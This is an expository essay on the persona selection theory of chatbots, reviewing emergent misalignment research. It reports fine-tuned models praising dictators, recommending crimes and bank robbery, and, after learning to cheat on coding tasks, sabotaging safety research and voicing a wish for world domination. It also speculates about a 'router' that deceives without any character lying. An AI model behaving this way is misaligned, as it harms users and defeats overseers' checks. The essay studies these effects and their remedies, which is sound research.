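Fine-tuning with rewards or example answers also affects which kind of author a model imitates, because each answer is new evidence about who is speaking. A pretrained model can imitate many authors, but users expect a chatbot to behave like one dependable character whatever they type. Developers therefore fine-tune the model on dialogues, rewarding good answers or showing it examples of them.

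### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, build a theory of chatbots on this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas. In their theory, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, such as real people, fictional people and the AI systems in science fiction, and fine-tuning then refines one of them, the *Assistant*. The model writes the Assistant's lines in a dialogue with a user. If this is right, the best way to predict a chatbot's behavior is to ask what the Assistant is like, including what it believes and wants.

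A strict version treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating. Let $a$ be a kind of character, and let the training data pair each prompt $x_i$ with an answer $y_i$. Then

$$p(a \mid \text{data}) \propto p(a) \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, a)$$

Mixture IRL used this same rule to sort trajectories into groups, and here we apply it to the Assistant. Suppose a user asks for help with an ordinary program, and the answer contains an unrequested security hole. The table uses invented numbers for three kinds of character.

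| Character | Probability before training | Chance of adding a hole unasked | After one such answer | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and helpful | 94% | 1% | 48% | 3% |
| Careless | 5% | 10% | 26% | 16% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 26% | 81% |

Careless programmers start out five times as common as malicious ones, but they make this mistake less often, so each repetition makes malice more likely. If the user had asked for insecure code to show to a class, all three characters would supply it equally often, say 90% of the time, and the probabilities would stay at 94%, 5% and 1%.

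Marks and colleagues review several kinds of evidence, including two experiments. In one, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the 19th century. In the other, they trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." The model then used German when told to answer as Pangolin, so the description had the same effect as examples of Pangolin's German responses, which the model had not been trained on.

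Chatbots also describe themselves in ways that fine-tuning is unlikely to have rewarded. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's answer with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI.

Some of this evidence is easy to explain after the fact. A chatbot that says "our ancestors" may have picked up the phrase without simulating anyone. A better test would keep the model's outputs the same and change only what they imply about the speaker.

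### The insecure code experiment

Betley and colleagues ran such a test in 2025, and Nadaf (2026) summarizes its design in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code written in reply to ordinary programming requests. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. This happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and in 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

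*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the results of two controls. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and training on the same insecure code mostly did not produce it when the user asked for the code as material for a security course.

The second control matters more. The model learns to write nearly the same code in both versions, so if the code alone explained the misconduct, both should produce it equally. But the programmer's motive differs. Someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's software is probably careless or hostile, while someone who writes a flawed program for a teacher is being helpful.

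Developers now use the same trick as a remedy, called *inoculation prompting*. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the training prompts explicitly asked for cheating, Claude no longer expressed that desire. Anthropic compares this to the difference between learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

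However, the strict Bayesian version predicts more misalignment than the original experiment found. After 6,000 unrequested security holes, the formula would make malice practically certain, yet between 80% and 94% of the answers were not misaligned. A malicious person might answer most questions normally, which would explain part of the gap. Marks and colleagues also consider the strict version too strong.

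The control doesn't always work as cleanly. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller open model, on both datasets. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the educational version. Only a more sensitive measurement showed a difference in the expected direction. The first training step raised the probability of misaligned answers more for the insecure code than for the same code with an educational purpose, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two shared. Nadaf also cites a 2026 study in which emergent misalignment largely failed to reproduce across open models.

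### Bad advice, and rewards for giving it

The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every dataset of wrong answers caused broad misconduct, and the matching datasets of correct answers did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones, which fits the idea that subtle errors are more likely to come from bad intentions and less likely to be jokes.

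These experiments also bear on a simpler explanation, that narrow fine-tuning "erodes" safety alignment, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* puts it. If bad behavior were only what remained after safety training wore off, a model without that training should have shown it from the start. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It misbehaved in a few narrow areas before fine-tuning, but only training on wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, and it then became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

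Wang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and rewarded it for wrong answers. The model wrote these answers itself, but unlike in self-delusion, they were rewarded from outside the model, so they were real evidence of what its trainers wanted. The training again led to broad misconduct. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the training activated something the model already had. Some of the model's written reasoning named the character it was playing, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT".

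### Looking for the character inside the network

Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o's internal activity for this character using a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a model's activity into separate features, here 2.1 million. They trained it on the kind of text GPT-4o had seen in pretraining and picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most in the misaligned models. They then steered the model with each feature to see which affected its behavior.

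The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the *toxic persona* feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other effective features responded to sarcasm, including one for long passages of deliberately terrible advice. This suggests that a model trained on wrong answers may be imitating a villain, a satirist or some mixture of the two.

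The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose when 5% of the training data was bad, whereas misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The change was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the model's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. This would be expected if fine-tuning had switched between characters the model had already learned, although any shallow change might be as easy to undo.

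Wang and colleagues picked the feature by examining models that were already misaligned, so it could be a by-product of the misalignment. Nadaf avoided this problem by looking for the character before any bad training. The model read the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in internal activity reflected the description of the speaker. Differences from four unrelated subjects, including medicine and code, shared a small set of directions, or a *subspace*.

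Nadaf then changed the model's activity along these directions.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same training with the persona directions removed | 0.0% |
| Same training with random directions removed | 27.5% |
| No bad training, persona directions added | up to 45.4% |

This is the best evidence so far that emergent misalignment uses something that existed before the bad training. But the model trained with the persona directions removed also failed to learn to give the bad advice. The intervention may have prevented it from representing a bad character, or perhaps any character, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn the narrow lesson without the broad misconduct. Removing the directions after training eliminated only about a third of the misconduct. All of these results come from one model.

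Nadaf also tested whether the training data act as evidence about the speaker. Someone who gives bad advice on four subjects is more likely to be a bad person in general than someone who gives the same amount of bad advice on one. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects had a larger effect than the separate parts could explain, on a measure based on the probabilities of prepared answers, but the excess was only about a tenth of the total effect. The rate of misaligned answers was 26.9% with four subjects and averaged 15.4% with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

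### Where the character comes from

If fine-tuning selects a character, the character must come from earlier training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for its sources. They found features that control misalignment in four open models, then searched a million web pages for those that activated the features most. The models' training data isn't public, so they used pages from a similar public collection. The top results included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

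Training on these pages did not make the models misaligned when Vetter and colleagues turned each page into the answer to a suitable question, keeping its human-written content and tone. The misalignment rate never exceeded 4.58%, and the model that reached it also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When a language model instead wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, training on this new text produced misaligned answers up to 10.42% of the time, with few incoherent ones. The model that reached 10.42% had a misalignment rate of only 3.96% when the same procedure used randomly chosen pages, so the content of the pages also mattered.

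Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the Assistant's role. On this reading, a villainous reply in the Assistant's place suggests that the Assistant is a villain, whereas a story about a villain only teaches the model about villains. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that some other property of machine-written text makes it effective.

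Other work, such as the early persona vectors of Moskvoretskii and colleagues, also supports the division between learning a character and selecting it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tried to instill values in a persona from the first token of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, its model scored 52.1% on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the advantage appeared only after fine-tuning. It is harder to tell whether Nadaf's subspace fits this division, because it came from a model that was already a chatbot and it overlaps with the direction that represents the Assistant.

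### Predicting how far a behavior spreads

A useful theory should also predict how much a narrow lesson will spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on answers that were unsafe or excessively flattering in one subject and then tested them on others. For each pair of subjects, the results from all the models fell close to one line:

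$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Here $p_{\text{trained}}$ is the rate of bad answers in the training subject, $p_{\text{new}}$ is the rate in the other subject, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches out rates near 0% and 100%. For example, if $\alpha$ is −0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time will give unsafe home repair advice 31% of the time. If the first rate rises to 90%, the second rises to 61%.

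The researchers then predicted each model's results from the line fitted to the other models. The line typically explained 67% of the variation for unsafe answers and 94% for flattery. There were exceptions, such as one model in which training on unsafe sports answers spread to medicine much less than in the others.

Training longer or with a different learning rate mostly moved a model along the line, so these settings reduced the spread only by making the model learn the trained behavior less strongly. Training only the last three layers changed the slope for unsafe behavior. Between medical advice and home repairs, the slope was 0.37 when only the last three layers were trained and 0.63 when only the first three were. A model could therefore learn to give unsafe medical advice with less effect on other subjects. For flattery, the choice of layers made little difference.

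The shared line suggests that different models connect these subjects in similar ways, perhaps because they learned from similar text. But the effect of the layers is a problem for the strict Bayesian version. The training examples provide the same evidence about the speaker whichever layers change, so a reasoner who followed Bayes' rule would draw the same conclusion each time.

### One bad character or several

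The "misaligned persona" varies among fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a model on six kinds of bad data and asked it to assess itself. Some of the versions that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, but others identified as aligned AI systems.

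*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites further evidence against the view that fine-tuning causes a general switch to an evil persona. The distance between a question and the fine-tuning data predicted how harmful the answer would be, but prompting the model to play an evil character produced a different pattern. Losing good traits may matter as well as gaining bad ones. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features weaken in misaligned models, and that reactivating certain ones restores good behavior.

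The persona selection model is consistent with all of this, since fiction contains hypocrites as well as open villains. But almost any behavior resembles some character, so the theory is only informative when it predicts which character a dataset will bring out.

### Obedience and simplicity as rival explanations

Fine-tuning might leave the model just as willing to please users but change what it assumes they want. In the insecure code data, people ask for ordinary programs and receive flawed ones. An obedient model could fit this data by assuming that the users secretly wanted something harmful. In the educational control, users openly ask for flawed code for a course, so there is no hidden wish to infer. A change in assumptions about users and a change in the model's character therefore explain the control equally well.

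It would also help explain why emergent misalignment depends on the wording of prompts, a connection that *Persona-Model Collapse* mentions. It fits less well with reasoning that describes a bad character as the model's own role. A direct test would give the model a chance to harm a user who has clearly stated a harmless aim. A model playing a malicious character would sometimes harm that user, but an obedient model should not.

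Another explanation is that broad misconduct is easier to learn. To give bad advice only about medicine, a model must also learn to recognize medical questions, which it doesn't need to do if it gives bad advice about everything. Both *Persona-Model Collapse* and Nadaf cite research that found the broad behavior easier to learn.

This explanation is compatible with personas, since Nadaf suggests that a character already stored in the network makes the broad solution easy. Simplicity alone doesn't explain why archaic bird names should lead a model to mention 38 states. That makes sense only if the model has learned which habits go together in the people who wrote its training text.

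A decisive experiment would change which traits occur together in the pretraining data. Researchers could pretrain a model on text in which people who give bad medical advice are otherwise no worse than anyone else, then fine-tune it on bad medical advice. If fine-tuning works by inferring the author, the misconduct should stay within medicine. If behaving badly in general is easier to learn for reasons unrelated to authors, the misconduct should still spread. Early results from small networks trained by Joshi and colleagues hint at author inference, since truthfulness spread only when the authors in the data were consistent.

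*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers trained a large model on documents that broke the association between cheating on tasks and bad behavior in general. After this training, learning to cheat no longer made the model broadly misaligned. This result is difficult to explain by simplicity alone, unless the documents also made the broadly misaligned solution harder to learn.

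### Goals that no author had

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's character fully explains a chatbot's behavior, or whether fine-tuning also creates goals that belong to no character. They are also unsure whether their theory will remain accurate as fine-tuning becomes longer and more intensive. Programs have reached superhuman strength at Go through reinforcement learning without any human games to imitate, so goal-directed behavior doesn't have to come from a persona.

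They describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the language model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, the model is an alien agent playing the part of the Assistant. People in the field often picture this agent as a *shoggoth*, a monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. Between these is a *router*, a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play. If a company rewards a chatbot for keeping users engaged, the model could learn to switch to whichever character holds the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even though no character wanted it.

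A router, which selects the character a model plays, could deceive people without any character lying. For example, a model might be able to play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If training rewards the model for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn either to play Alice as a liar or to switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know. Checking the model's internal activity for signs of lying might detect the first strategy but miss the second.

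The evidence on these possibilities is mixed. Outside the dialogue format, fine-tuned models mostly behave like pretrained ones. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a request for a poem about cats as part of a computer file and continued the file when the request lacked the usual formatting. An alien agent with firm goals would probably have shown some sign of those goals.

But in another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a user's message about a coin flip. Heads meant the Assistant would solve a probability problem, and tails meant it would help poison a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it favored the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while the pretrained model it was based on usually gave both outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text written in the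 user's voice. The Assistant's traits may have carried over to other characters, or the model as a whole may have acquired the preference.

Marks and colleagues saw no sign that their theory became less accurate during 2025, when fine-tuning grew substantially, but they think it may in the future. They expect that scaling up fine-tuning massively would give goals outside any persona more opportunity to form. They are less sure which tasks would make a model less like a persona, but they suggest that very unfamiliar ones might, such as directly running equipment in hundreds of factories.

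One way to detect a goal that belongs to none of the characters a model imitates would be to have the same fine-tuned model play different characters. If a chatbot trained for engagement stopped seeking attention when asked to play a reserved librarian, the goal probably belonged to the Assistant. If the chatbot found ways to keep the reader from leaving whether it was playing the librarian, playing a pirate or just continuing a web page, the explanation would have to lie outside any one character. A single such result would not be enough, because a strong trait of the Assistant can also leak into other voices, as the coin flip shows. The case for a new goal would be much stronger if the model gave up traits that define its characters whenever doing so increased engagement.
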